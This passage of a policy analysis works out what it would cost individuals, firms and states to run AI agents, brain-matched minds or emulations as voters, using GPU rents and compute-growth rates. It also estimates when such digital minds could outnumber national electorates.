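Arbel and colleagues propose handling liability through a new kind of company that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. The law could then hold the company responsible without counting the AIs inside it. Giving each such company a vote would not solve the copying problem, because an owner could gain votes by registering more companies.

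## What a voter costs per year, and how many an individual, a firm or a state could afford

Renting enough hardware to run one agent continuously costs about $450 a year at late-2026 prices. A mind in the brain-match case costs about $82,000 a year, and an emulation costs at least $82 million. A billionaire could pay to run more agents for a year than Goa has voters. A million brain-match minds would cost more per year than OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 2026.

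### Renting a chip

Four price measures from October and November 2026 put the rent of an H100 between $2.74 and $2.95 an hour. The lowest is an index of transactions at smaller cloud companies, reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, about plans to trade computing on a Chicago futures exchange, gives $2.77 from the data company Silicon Data. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows $2.82. The highest, $2.95, comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name its index. At $2.80 an hour, renting one H100 for a year costs about $24,500.

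Advertised prices are higher. The median of 36 listings in mid-October was $3.53, EconoTimes reports, and the cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

Large customers have paid less. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its fleet grew that year from about 390,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If the fleet averaged around a million over the year, OpenAI paid roughly $1.80 an hour for each. But a bulk buyer may get no discount during a shortage. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. If the part of Colossus 2 was the same size as Colossus 1, the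 full rent would be $25,000 a year per H100-equivalent, almost exactly the market price.

The indexes agree much more closely on the current price than on how it has changed. Silicon Data's price was below $2 in late 2025, so it has risen by more than a third. SemiAnalysis' index was already at $2.80 in November 2025 and has hardly moved. However, *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that prices in SemiAnalysis' survey of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

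Newer chips don't make arithmetic cheaper to rent. A B300 cost $7.19 an hour on 24 November, up from $4.55 a year earlier, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. EconoTimes reported a price of $10.85 four days later, about 50% more. Since a B300 does the arithmetic of about 2.5 H100s, those prices work out at $2.90 to $4.30 per H100-equivalent. The newer chip can still be better for agents with long contexts, because it holds many more of these agents.

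### Owning a chip

The rent can be checked against an owner's costs. Epoch AI uses a purchase price of $26,000 for an H100 in 2025, and Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a cloud vendor's price guide, found cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. The chip also needs a server, a network, electricity and a building. Data centres draw roughly twice the rated power of their AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a data centre draws about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 rated at 700 watts.

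The table shows these costs spread over a working life of three or six years. The chip price and power draw come from the figures above, and the other inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Cost per H100 | Per year, six-year life | Per year, three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, $26,000 | $4,300 | $8,700 |
| Its share of server and network, $13,000 | $2,200 | $4,300 |
| Electricity, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $1,000 | $1,000 |
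| Building, $12,000 per kilowatt over 15 years | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| Staff and repairs | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $9,600 | $16,100 |
| Per hour | $1.10 | $1.84 |

Owning therefore costs about 40% to 65% as much as renting, before interest on the money tied up in the hardware. The hardware's assumed lifetime affects the cost of owning more than the price of electricity does. Companies disagree about that lifetime, with some favouring about three years and others longer, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Current rents support the longer figure. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found every chip it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than steady depreciation over six years would predict. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent than it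 had in January. Rents might fall quickly if the chip shortage ended.

Google and Amazon can own hardware for even less, because they design some of their own chips and pay only their manufacturing partners. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar Google spends on its TPU v6e buys 5.9 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on an H100. At that ratio, chips with the peak performance of one H100 cost Google about $4,400, or about $740 a year over six years.

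In China, an H100 server was on offer for 3.4 million yuan in September 2026, while the same model rented for up to 85,000 yuan a month, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. SMM warns that the sale price is a single quotation. At the highest rent, an owner would need 40 months to recover the purchase price, even with no running costs. An American owner with the costs in the table could recover the price of the hardware in less than two years at $2.80 an hour.

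### The price of a mind-year

The table applies these chip costs to each kind of mind. The agent rows use the counts based on OpenAI's token output, which were 54 minds per H100-equivalent at thinking pace and 1.7 to 16 at human output on software tasks.

| Voter | H100-equivalents per mind | Rented at $2.80 an hour | Owned for six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at thinking pace | 0.018 | $450 | $180 |
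| Agent matching human output, GPT-5 at its most frugal | 0.06 | $1,500 | $580 |
| Agent matching human output, GPT-5 at its most wasteful | 0.6 | $15,000 | $5,800 |
| Brain-match mind | 3.3 | $82,000 | $32,000 |
| Emulation, arithmetic only | 3,300 | $82 million | $32 million |
| Emulation held in fast memory | 100,000 | $2.5 billion | $960 million |

Each extra ten cents in the hourly rent adds about $16 to the yearly cost of an agent and $2,900 to that of a brain-match mind. The rent still affects the yearly cost less than the kind of mind does. Spheron found providers charging $2.20 and $12.29 for an H100, a less than sixfold difference, whereas a brain-match mind costs 180 times as much as an agent.

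Memory needs can raise the price of an agent. Renting a B300 at $7.19 an hour costs $63,000 a year. If the closely related GB300 rents for the same amount and holds 63 Kimi K2.6 agents with 128,000-token contexts, each agent costs $1,000 a year. With 8,000-token contexts, each costs about $63 a year. Frontier models need far more memory per agent, and the agent counts Li and Bye calculated for them imply roughly $12,000 to $60,000 per agent a year.

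Someone who bought tokens from an AI company would also pay that company's margin. A mind thinking at 8.4 tokens a second produces about 266 million tokens a year, so $450 a year works out to $1.70 per million tokens. If the company charged $10 per million, the same mind would cost about $2,700 a year. A sponsor can avoid the margin by renting chips and running an open model.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each of its H100-equivalents. With 54 agents running on each, that is about 20 watts per agent, the same as a human brain uses.

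### A million voters, and a billion

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, judging by Epoch AI's remark that $1 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure would be almost 1% of it. The table uses $110 trillion and assumes that rents stay at $2.80 however many chips the sponsor wants.

| Voter | One million, per year | One billion, per year | Cost of a billion against world output | H100-equivalents for a billion |
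|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at thinking pace | $450 million | $450 billion | 0.4% | 18 million |
| Agent matching human output | $1.5 to 15 billion | $1.5 to 15 trillion | 1.4% to 14% | 61 to 610 million |
| Brain-match mind | $82 billion | $82 trillion | 75% | 3.3 billion |
| Emulation, arithmetic only | $82 trillion | $82,000 trillion | 750 times | 3.3 trillion |

A billion agents running at thinking pace would cost less than half of what the world is spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026. They would outnumber India's registered voters and need about as much hardware as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

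No sponsor, however rich, could run a billion brain-match minds on current hardware, because at 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent they would draw about 3,600 gigawatts, roughly as much electricity as the whole world now uses. Even a million emulations would cost three quarters of world output for the arithmetic alone.

A million agents, nearly enough to match Goa's electoral roll, would cost about $450 million a year, and enough agents to match the 211 million active registered voters in the United States would cost $95 billion. Reversing a 1% margin among Americans who voted in 2024 would take 1.6 million votes, which would cost about $720 million with agents and $130 billion with brain-match minds. The 538 votes that could have changed Florida's result in 2000 would cost $243,000 with agents, $44 million with brain-match minds and $44 billion with emulations.

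### What each sponsor could run

An individual with $1 billion a year could rent about 41,000 H100s. Elon Musk has influence over far more computing power through his companies. SpaceX, which now includes the AI company that built Colossus, secured $40 billion of debt to buy AI chips and expand its data centres, according to Asianet Newsable. ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports that a B300 system sells for about $600,000 outside China. If each system holds the usual eight chips, the whole loan could buy the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s, enough to run 72 million agents at thinking pace. However, the money belongs to SpaceX and its lenders, who would presumably object to using it to run digital voters.

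The table includes two firms as examples. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total.

The two examples for a state are the United States spending 1% of its annual output, or about $330 billion, on voters, and China using every chip its companies own. Those companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

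| Sponsor | H100-equivalents | Agents at thinking pace | Agents matching human output | Brain-match minds | Emulations, arithmetic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, $1 billion a year | 41,000 | 2.2 million | 67,000 to 670,000 | 12,000 | 12 |
| Individual, $10 billion a year | 410,000 | 22 million | 0.7 to 6.7 million | 120,000 | 120 |
| OpenAI's 2026 computing budget | 2 million | 110 million | 3.4 to 34 million | 610,000 | 610 |
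| Google's fleet | 5 million | 270 million | 8 to 82 million | 1.5 million | 1,500 |
| Chinese companies' chips | 1.2 million | 63 million | 1.9 to 19 million | 350,000 | 350 |
| United States, 1% of output | 13 million | 730 million | 22 to 220 million | 4 million | 4,000 |

On these figures, the $1 billion individual could run twice as many thinking-pace agents as Goa has voters, and Google could run more than the United States has active registered voters. If the law required brain-match minds, Google could still run more than Goa has voters, but fewer than 1% of the number of active registered voters in the United States, and the individual could run only enough to change a very close result.

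Google's whole fleet of chips could do the arithmetic for 1,500 emulations. But it would hold only about 50 if each emulation had to stay in fast memory and Google's chips had as much memory per unit of arithmetic as H100s.

All the agent counts are based on modest contexts. For frontier models with long contexts, Li and Bye's estimate implies between 0.4 and 2 agents per H100-equivalent, so the individual's $1 billion would support only 16,000 to 84,000 agents.

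### Whether the chips are there to rent

The number of available chips limits what a budget can buy. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take weeks or months to install, so Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. At $2.80 an hour, the American government's $330 billion would have rented nearly all the AI computing in the world, but no market would supply that much at that price. Epoch AI expected the stock to roughly triple during 2026, but the government would still need about a third of it.

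An individual spending $10 billion would need about 3% of the chips running at the end of 2025, which is more than Colossus 1 contains. Almost all chips are already in use. SemiAnalysis found early in 2026 that customers could no longer rent any type of chip on demand, because those who had them would not give them up. In November, Nvidia's finance chief said that the computing it had supplied to cloud companies was running at full capacity, and that some multi-year contracts for H100-generation chips had been renewed at twice the old price, according to ITHome. A new buyer would have to outbid existing customers or wait for more chips.

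Prices fall when more computing capacity becomes available. After the American government moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, data centres in Asia tried to sell their spare capacity to American customers. The B300's rent fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times. That is a drop of only 7%, so a sponsor should not expect prices to fall much when one group of customers leaves the market.

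The same restrictions would affect a foreign sponsor directly. Shipments of advanced chips to four countries in South-east Asia now need US government permission. A B300 system reportedly sold in China for 18.5 million yuan (about $2.8 million) in October, more than four times the price elsewhere. A Chinese sponsor would have trouble expanding the fleet in the table, though that fleet may be larger than shown because Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese computing leave out smuggled chips. The Chinese state also doesn't own these chips. Epoch AI counts them as Chinese because the companies that bought them are based in China, so the government would have to requisition or rent them.

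Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A sponsor who wanted to run tens of millions of agents would almost certainly have to rent computing power from one of them, and that company could refuse.

The companies that develop the best-known models mostly rent their computing from these owners. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing that five developers used in December 2025, along with the number of agents each developer could run if it used all of that computing for them.

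| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Agents at thinking pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 94 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 86 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 64 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 54 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 33 million |

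No single developer could have run enough digital minds to match the 158 million Americans who voted in 2024, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind together could have. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so if either tried to create an electorate, the cloud companies could stop it by ending the contract. Google owns both its models and its hardware, so no cloud company could stop it this way.

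### Minds that earn wages

A digital mind could work for a living and still vote. Its cost to the sponsor would then be:

net cost = price of a mind-year − hours worked × hourly earnings

An agent running at thinking pace costs about five cents an hour, or $450 a year. It would need 3.3 to 33 hours for a software task that takes a person one hour, so the computing for that task costs between 17 cents and $1.70. If customers paid $10 for each such task, the agent would cover its yearly cost by completing 45 of them. At the slowest rate this would take about 1,500 hours, leaving 7,260 hours of the year in which it could work for profit or do nothing. A sponsor could run an electorate of such agents at no net cost as long as the work lasted.

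Brain-match minds are closer to breaking even. One that worked 2,000 hours a year, about the same as a full-time human employee, would have to earn $41 an hour to pay for itself. If it earned $30, it would bring in $60,000 and leave the sponsor with a bill of $22,000. Since it has no body to rest, it could work 4,000 hours at the same wage and make a profit of $38,000. An emulation would have to earn more than $9,000 an hour, day and night, to cover its computing costs.

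Wages would probably fall as millions of new workers arrived. Hanson expects competition among ems to push their pay down towards the cost of the hardware they run on. The minds could then still support themselves, but only as long as somebody had more work for them, so the demand for labour would limit the size of the electorate. AI prices already show signs of similar pressure. Nvidia's finance chief said in November 2026 that token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May, while chip rents had risen, ITHome reports. An agent that sold the same number of tokens from the same chip would have lost more than half its income while its rent went up. Owners can avoid this loss of income only by getting more tokens out of each chip.

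A legislature that gave digital minds the vote might also let them keep their wages. They could then rent their own hardware, and the sponsor would pay only to start them. But the sponsor could no longer threaten to switch them off for voting against its wishes.

If the minds do no paid work, the sponsor gives up whatever else the hardware could have earned, which removes most of the advantage of owning chips. Google might spend less than $10,000 a year on the equivalent of an H100, but if it could rent that capacity out for $24,500, using it for idle voters costs $24,500. Filling its whole fleet with them would mean giving up about $120 billion a year.

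AI developers' revenues suggest a similar figure. Anthropic's sales were running at $30 billion a year by the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about $25,000 a year for each of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents it had used in December. Some of the chips are used for training and research, so those that serve customers must earn more than the average. If half serve customers, as at OpenAI in 2025, each brings in about $50,000 a year, and every thinking-pace agent that displaced a customer would cost Anthropic over $900 a year in lost sales.

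A developer could avoid that loss if agents already working for customers qualified as voters. About half of OpenAI's computing went to serving its products in 2025. Half of its December fleet could run 47 million agents at thinking pace, and customers were already paying for them. But many customer conversations last only minutes, so a rule requiring voters to run for longer would exclude the agents in them.

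### Compared with campaign spending

OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, estimated shortly before the 2024 elections that the federal campaigns would cost about $15.9 billion, including $5.5 billion for the presidential race. With 158 million people voting, that is about $100 per voter, including about $35 for the presidential race.

Running an agent continuously would cost far more than campaigns spend on each voter. It would cost about $900 over a two-year federal election cycle and $1,800 over the four years between presidential elections. The cost depends heavily on the minimum running time the law requires. If the law required 1,000 hours a year, two years would cost about $103, almost the same as campaigns spend on each voter. If it required one day a year, two years would cost $2.50, and an agent that ran for only ten minutes per election would cost about one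 cent plus storage.

But campaigns spend more than $100 for each vote they gain, because most people would have voted, and voted the same way, without seeing an advertisement, and the two sides' spending partly cancels out. If all the spending in 2024 had changed 1% of the votes, each of those 1.6 million votes would have cost about $10,000, or about $3,500 counting only the presidential money. The 1% is only an illustration, but the total spending would have had to change roughly 11% of all votes to bring the cost per vote down to $900, the cost of keeping an agent for two years.

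Converting an opponent's supporter changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it, while adding an instance changes it by only one. Even if every campaign vote in the example were a conversion, the campaign would pay $5,000 for each vote of margin, over five times as much as the sponsor of an always-running agent. A brain-match mind kept for two years would cost about $164,000, so a sponsor limited to those minds would do better to buy advertisements.

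## How quickly the number could grow

The number of digital voters would probably jump within hours or days from one suitable mind to as many copies as its owner's chips could run. After that, it could probably grow only as fast as manufacturers supplied more chips and developers found ways to run each mind on fewer of them.

### The jump

To fill a data centre with copies of an agent, the owner has to send the model's weights to every rack, load them into memory and start the instances. Kimi K2.6's weights are 500 gigabytes, which a flash drive can read in 71 seconds at 7 gigabytes a second. Every rack that has the weights can pass them to another, so the number of racks with a copy can double every 71 seconds. GB300 chips equivalent to a million H100s fill about 5,600 racks. Sending the weights to all of them takes 13 doublings, or about 15 minutes. If the links between racks carried only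 1 gigabyte a second, this would take just under two hours.

Copying the file to a much larger stock of chips would take only slightly longer. If the world's stock triples to 60 million H100-equivalents during 2026, as Epoch AI expected, reaching every rack would take 19 doublings, or 23 minutes at the faster speed.

Emulations would spread more slowly. Loading one spiking-network emulation of 8,000 terabytes takes more than an hour, even from 267 drives at once. Sixty million H100-equivalents could hold about 600 such emulations in fast memory. Going from one to 600 takes ten doublings. That would take about 12 hours if the network can keep up with the drives, or five days if it runs at a tenth of their speed.

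Freeing the chips would probably take longer than copying the files, because nearly all of them are already in use. A developer can stop its own training runs at any time and run copies on the same hardware. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have run 94 million thinking-pace agents or about 520,000 brain-match minds. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a developer that wanted more would have to negotiate for other people's chips. A reasonable guess is that filling chips the owner already controls would take about a day, and getting many more would take months.

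Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap held, anyone with enough chips could repeat the jump about four months after the first developer, without its permission.

Whether a suitable mind already exists depends on what the law requires. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. They might still qualify under a law with a lower standard. A higher standard would delay the jump but make it larger, because the stock of chips would keep growing. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the first suitable mind could start with about six times as many copies after a two-year delay.

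### The growth formula

Once the available chips are full, the simplest assumption is that the number of minds multiplies by the same factor every year. The number after t years is then the starting number times the growth factor to the power t. Solving for t gives:

t = ln(target ÷ start) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

Li and Bye's low estimate is that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million frontier agents. Reaching one billion from there would take a 30.3-fold increase. The capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the increase would take ln(30.3) ÷ ln(4.6), or about 2.2 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2.5-fold growth a year, it would take 3.7 years. Counting from the end of 2027, the number would pass a billion in early 2030 at the faster rate or late 2031 at the slower one.

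The formula also gives the delay for a sponsor who controls only part of the hardware. With 2.5-fold annual growth, a sponsor with a tenth of the world's chips reaches any target about 2.5 years later than all the chips together could, which is ln(10) ÷ ln(2.5).

### How fast the hardware grows

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The number of minds depends on the stock of working chips rather than on sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, because recent purchases far outweigh older ones.

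Some suppliers and buyers are growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The number of chips rose 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. Anthropic's spending on computing has been quadrupling every year, and OpenAI's has been tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

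Better chips account for part of the 2.5-fold growth. Performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives 1.68, so buyers must also spend about two thirds more each year. If spending stopped rising, growth in the stock would eventually slow to about 1.49-fold a year.

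The 4.6-fold figure is a less reliable guide to the long run. It covers a single year in which buyers moved from older servers to Blackwell racks with much more shared memory. The next generation of chips may not bring such a large improvement.

### How fast a mind gets cheaper

Better software can also increase the number of agents per chip. The fall in the price of a fixed level of AI ability is a rough guide to how fast this might happen, although the fall also has other causes. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that this price had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to the 13-fold yearly fall mentioned earlier.

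The researchers used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting both the price per token and the number of tokens used. OpenAI's o3, for example, answered doctoral-level science questions for an average of 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less.

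How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how new the ability is. Costs fell 39% to 43% a quarter on the games and 50% to 52% on the mathematics. Averaged across the five benchmarks, they fell 66% a quarter when a model had just reached a new level, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, the faster rate would cut costs about 75-fold and the slower rate just under fivefold.

A steep early fall in price would matter most if the first suitable agents were scarce. Suppose each agent needs 60 H100-equivalents, as in the earlier example of one that reasons at great length. A fleet of 480,000 H100-equivalents could then run 8,000 agents. If the price decline slowed steadily from 66% to 32% a quarter, the cost of running an agent would fall about 300-fold in two years. If that entire fall came from agents using less computing, the same fleet could run 2.4 million of them.

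But some of the fall in price probably came from smaller profit margins. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* explains that a developer may charge a scarcity premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Emberson and Roodman suggest this explanation but do not test it. A smaller margin lowers the price for a sponsor who buys tokens from an AI company, but doesn't increase the number of minds a chip can run.

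Developers may also train models to do well on the benchmarks, which would make useful ability look cheaper than it is. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the pre-2023 figures in the report's long-run comparison are extrapolations. Ordinary customers also save less than the report implies, because they don't constantly switch to the cheapest model. A sponsor of voters couldn't switch either if the law registered particular minds and forbade deleting them, because the sponsor would have to keep running the old ones.

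Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's earlier study found that the price per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and performance level. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* estimates that the cost of achieving a given score on coding tests halves about every two months, which would be a 64-fold fall each year. In one example, the cost of matching GPT-4's score on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks fell from about 60 cents to 0.14 cents. More conservative estimates for frontier models range from 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

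Software alone probably accounts for about a threefold improvement a year. This estimate uses only open models, to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and then removes the effect of cheaper hardware. It is the safest of these figures to combine with growth in the stock of chips.

Multiplying the headline rates would count the same improvements twice. The 13-fold price fall includes cheaper hardware, and the 2.5-fold growth in computing sold includes better chips. The 4.6-fold figure is another measure of hardware growth, so it should replace the 2.5 instead of multiplying it. Multiplying 4.6 by 13 would give 60-fold growth a year, enough to go from 33 million agents to a billion in ten months. Multiplying 2.5 by the threefold software gain instead gives 7.5-fold growth a year, which would take 20 months. Even the 20-month estimate assumes that better software reduces an agent's memory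 needs as much as its arithmetic.

Software gains apply mainly to the agent case. The brain-match case fixes the requirement at 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, so only more hardware can increase the number of minds. An emulation has to reproduce the activity of a brain's parts, and better simulation methods could reduce the computation this takes, but there is no measured yearly trend to extrapolate.

### When digital minds could outnumber each electorate

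The table shows estimates of when all the world's AI chips could run enough minds to match each electorate. The estimates assume 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and no software gains. Where there are two dates, the earlier assumes the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and the later assumes growth slows to 1.49-fold a year from 2030. The row for frontier agents starts from Li and Bye's low estimate instead.

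| Voter | Starting number | US active registered voters | India's roll | World's adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at thinking pace, modest context | 3.2 billion, end of 2026 | Already possible | Already possible | 2027 |
| Frontier agent, low estimate | 33 million, end of 2027 | 2030 | 2031 or 2033 | 2033 or 2038 |
| Brain-match mind | 18 million, end of 2026 | 2029 | 2031 or 2032 | 2033 or 2037 |
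| Emulation, arithmetic only | 18,000, end of 2026 | 2037 or 2046 | 2038 or 2050 | 2040 or 2054 |

Starting from Li and Bye's high estimate of 171 million, frontier agents would outnumber India's registered voters earlier, in 2029. With 4.6-fold growth from the low estimate, they would outnumber registered voters in the United States in 2029, registered voters in India in 2030 and the world's adults in 2031.

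If each emulation had to stay in fast memory, it would need about 30 times as many chips as its arithmetic alone requires. That would delay the emulation dates by almost four years at 2.5-fold annual growth and by more than eight years at 1.49-fold.

The hardware could be ready by these dates, but suitable minds may not exist by then. If the first brain-match mind arrived in 2035, for example, there would already be enough hardware to match India's roll under either growth assumption. The number of such minds could then pass 925 million during the jump if the first mind's owner controlled enough of the chips. The first emulation is especially likely to arrive late because of the scanning problem.

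No sponsor controls all the chips, so the next table applies the formula to three sponsors from the end of 2026. The individual and the United States keep their yearly budgets fixed and benefit from the 1.49-fold improvement in chips per dollar. Google keeps a quarter of a chip stock that grows 2.5-fold a year. Agents also benefit from the threefold software gain.

| Sponsor | A billion agents at thinking pace | A million brain-match minds | A billion brain-match minds |
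|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, $1 billion a year | 4 years | 11 years | 28 years |
| United States, 1% of output | 3 months | Already possible | 14 years |
| Google, a quarter of the world's chips | Weeks | Already possible | 6 years |

The individual, who can already afford 2.2 million agents, would need about three years to afford as many as there are active registered voters in the United States. The same person would have to wait 28 years to afford a million emulations, even counting only the cost of their arithmetic.

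Falling chip costs help the fixed budgets only if rents follow them down, and in late 2026 rents did not. Still, 28 years of steady improvement would not be unusual for computing. Pplware reports that in the series Emberson and Roodman used for comparison, the cost of computing fell 1.51-fold a year from 1940 to 2001, almost the same as the recent rate for AI chips.

### What could slow the growth

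Within a decade, computing will probably be unable to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, because it would need too much electricity. Shiller says chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so computing that grows 2.5-fold a year needs about 1.8 times as much power each year. 60 million H100-equivalents would draw 66 gigawatts at OpenAI's rate of 1.1 kilowatts each. If that demand grew 1.8-fold a year, it would reach a tenth of the world's current electricity use by the end of 2029 and all of it by late 2033.

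Shiller is less worried about electricity in the near term. He estimates that 1% of the world's electricity would cost less than $100 billion a year and support about 10^23 FLOP/s, even without more efficient chips. He thinks producers could probably supply enough for 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP/s if AI were lucrative enough. With 2.5-fold growth, the world's chips would exceed 10^24 FLOP/s in early 2030.

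The emulation dates that assume constant 2.5-fold growth are not credible, because running 211 million emulations in 2037 would take about seven times as much electricity as the world uses now, even after ten years of efficiency gains. In 2029, running one brain-match mind for each registered American voter would take about 9% of the world's current electricity use, which is at least physically possible.

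Money would also run short. The world is spending roughly $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026. If that spending grew by two thirds a year, it would pass 10% of current world output in 2031.

Construction limits growth over shorter periods. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so a sponsor who decided to build one now could not use it until about the end of 2028. But some very large data centres are already under way. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Hyperion alone could then run about 200 million agents at thinking pace, nearly as many as the United States has active registered voters. Alternatively, it could run 1.1 million brain-match minds, slightly more than the number of voters in Goa.

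Memory shortages could delay both agents and emulations. Epoch AI estimated that by May 2026, memory accounted for nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips. Manufacturers could improve a chip's arithmetic without increasing the number of long-context agents it can hold. Demand for tokens also appears to be growing much faster than supply.

The most capable models are also becoming more expensive to run because they are larger and reason for longer. The price of running them on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, even as older abilities have become cheaper. The cost of training them has grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

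How a law defines ability would therefore affect how quickly the electorate could grow. If the law set a fixed standard, such as passing a particular test, each year's cheaper models would let a sponsor run more voters. If it required voters to match the best current AI, the cost per voter could rise every year. If the computing needed per mind tripled each year while hardware grew only 2.5-fold, the hardware would support fewer minds each year.

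Digital minds might speed up their own growth by designing better chips and software. But even millions of virtual researchers might not speed up progress in proportion to their number. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that progress could depend on how well they divide a problem, coordinate their work and combine the results.

### What published forecasts say

Shiller forecasts the number of digital minds up to 2050 in two ways. One estimates how many digital minds people and organisations will want, and the other how many the available hardware could run.

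For the demand-based forecast, he considers possible uses such as virtual friends, tutors, robot pets, employees and characters in simulations. For each, he estimates when a viable product will appear, how many potential customers it will have and what share of them will adopt it. His median estimates add up to 4.82 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The total multiplies by about 2.2 each year from 2030 to 2035, then grows by about 12% a year until 2050.

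Adding up the means gives far higher totals, 265 million in 2030 and 12.1 billion in 2050, because a few unlikely scenarios produce very large populations. In those scenarios, simulated people and replacements for office workers make up much of the total. In the median forecast, consumer products such as virtual friends and game characters are the most numerous. The sum of the medians is probably lower than the median of the total, since at least one use could easily become much more popular than its median forecast.

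The demand-based totals are a poor guide to how many digital minds a sponsor who wants votes would create. Shiller expects demand for social AI to depend on the size of the human population, because people can keep only so many friends or pets. But a sponsor could want millions of voters without interacting with any of them. Shiller also acknowledges that agents pursuing their own goals might reproduce and become very numerous, a possibility his consumer model leaves out.

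His hardware-based method is closer to the sponsor's problem. It multiplies the world's computing capacity by the share that goes to digital minds, then divides by the computing each one needs:

minds = total FLOP/s × share given to digital minds ÷ FLOP/s per mind

In one of Shiller's examples, digital minds use 0.1% of 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, which is 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Each mind needs 10^18 FLOP/s, so this is enough for twenty thousand minds. Shiller writes "two thousand active minds (2e4)", where the figure in brackets is right and "two thousand" is a mistake.

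Shiller considers shares of computing from 0.001% to 10% and finds 0.001% to 0.1% most plausible. With a share of 0.01%, his moderate scenario for computing growth, and minds as small as Llama-2 7B, the method gives 44 million minds in 2030 and 532 million in 2035. With a share of 0.1% and his rather optimistic scenario, it gives 508 million in 2030 and 13.8 billion in 2035. Shiller concludes that computing is unlikely to be the main limit on the number of digital minds, but this conclusion depends heavily on how small he allows them to be. In the moderate scenario, a 0.01% share would support only about 62,000 brain-match minds in 2030.

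The next table lists his five scenarios for the world's total computing capacity and the number of voters each could support in 2050 if sponsors controlled every chip. The voter numbers assume a utilization of 0.3 and enough memory.

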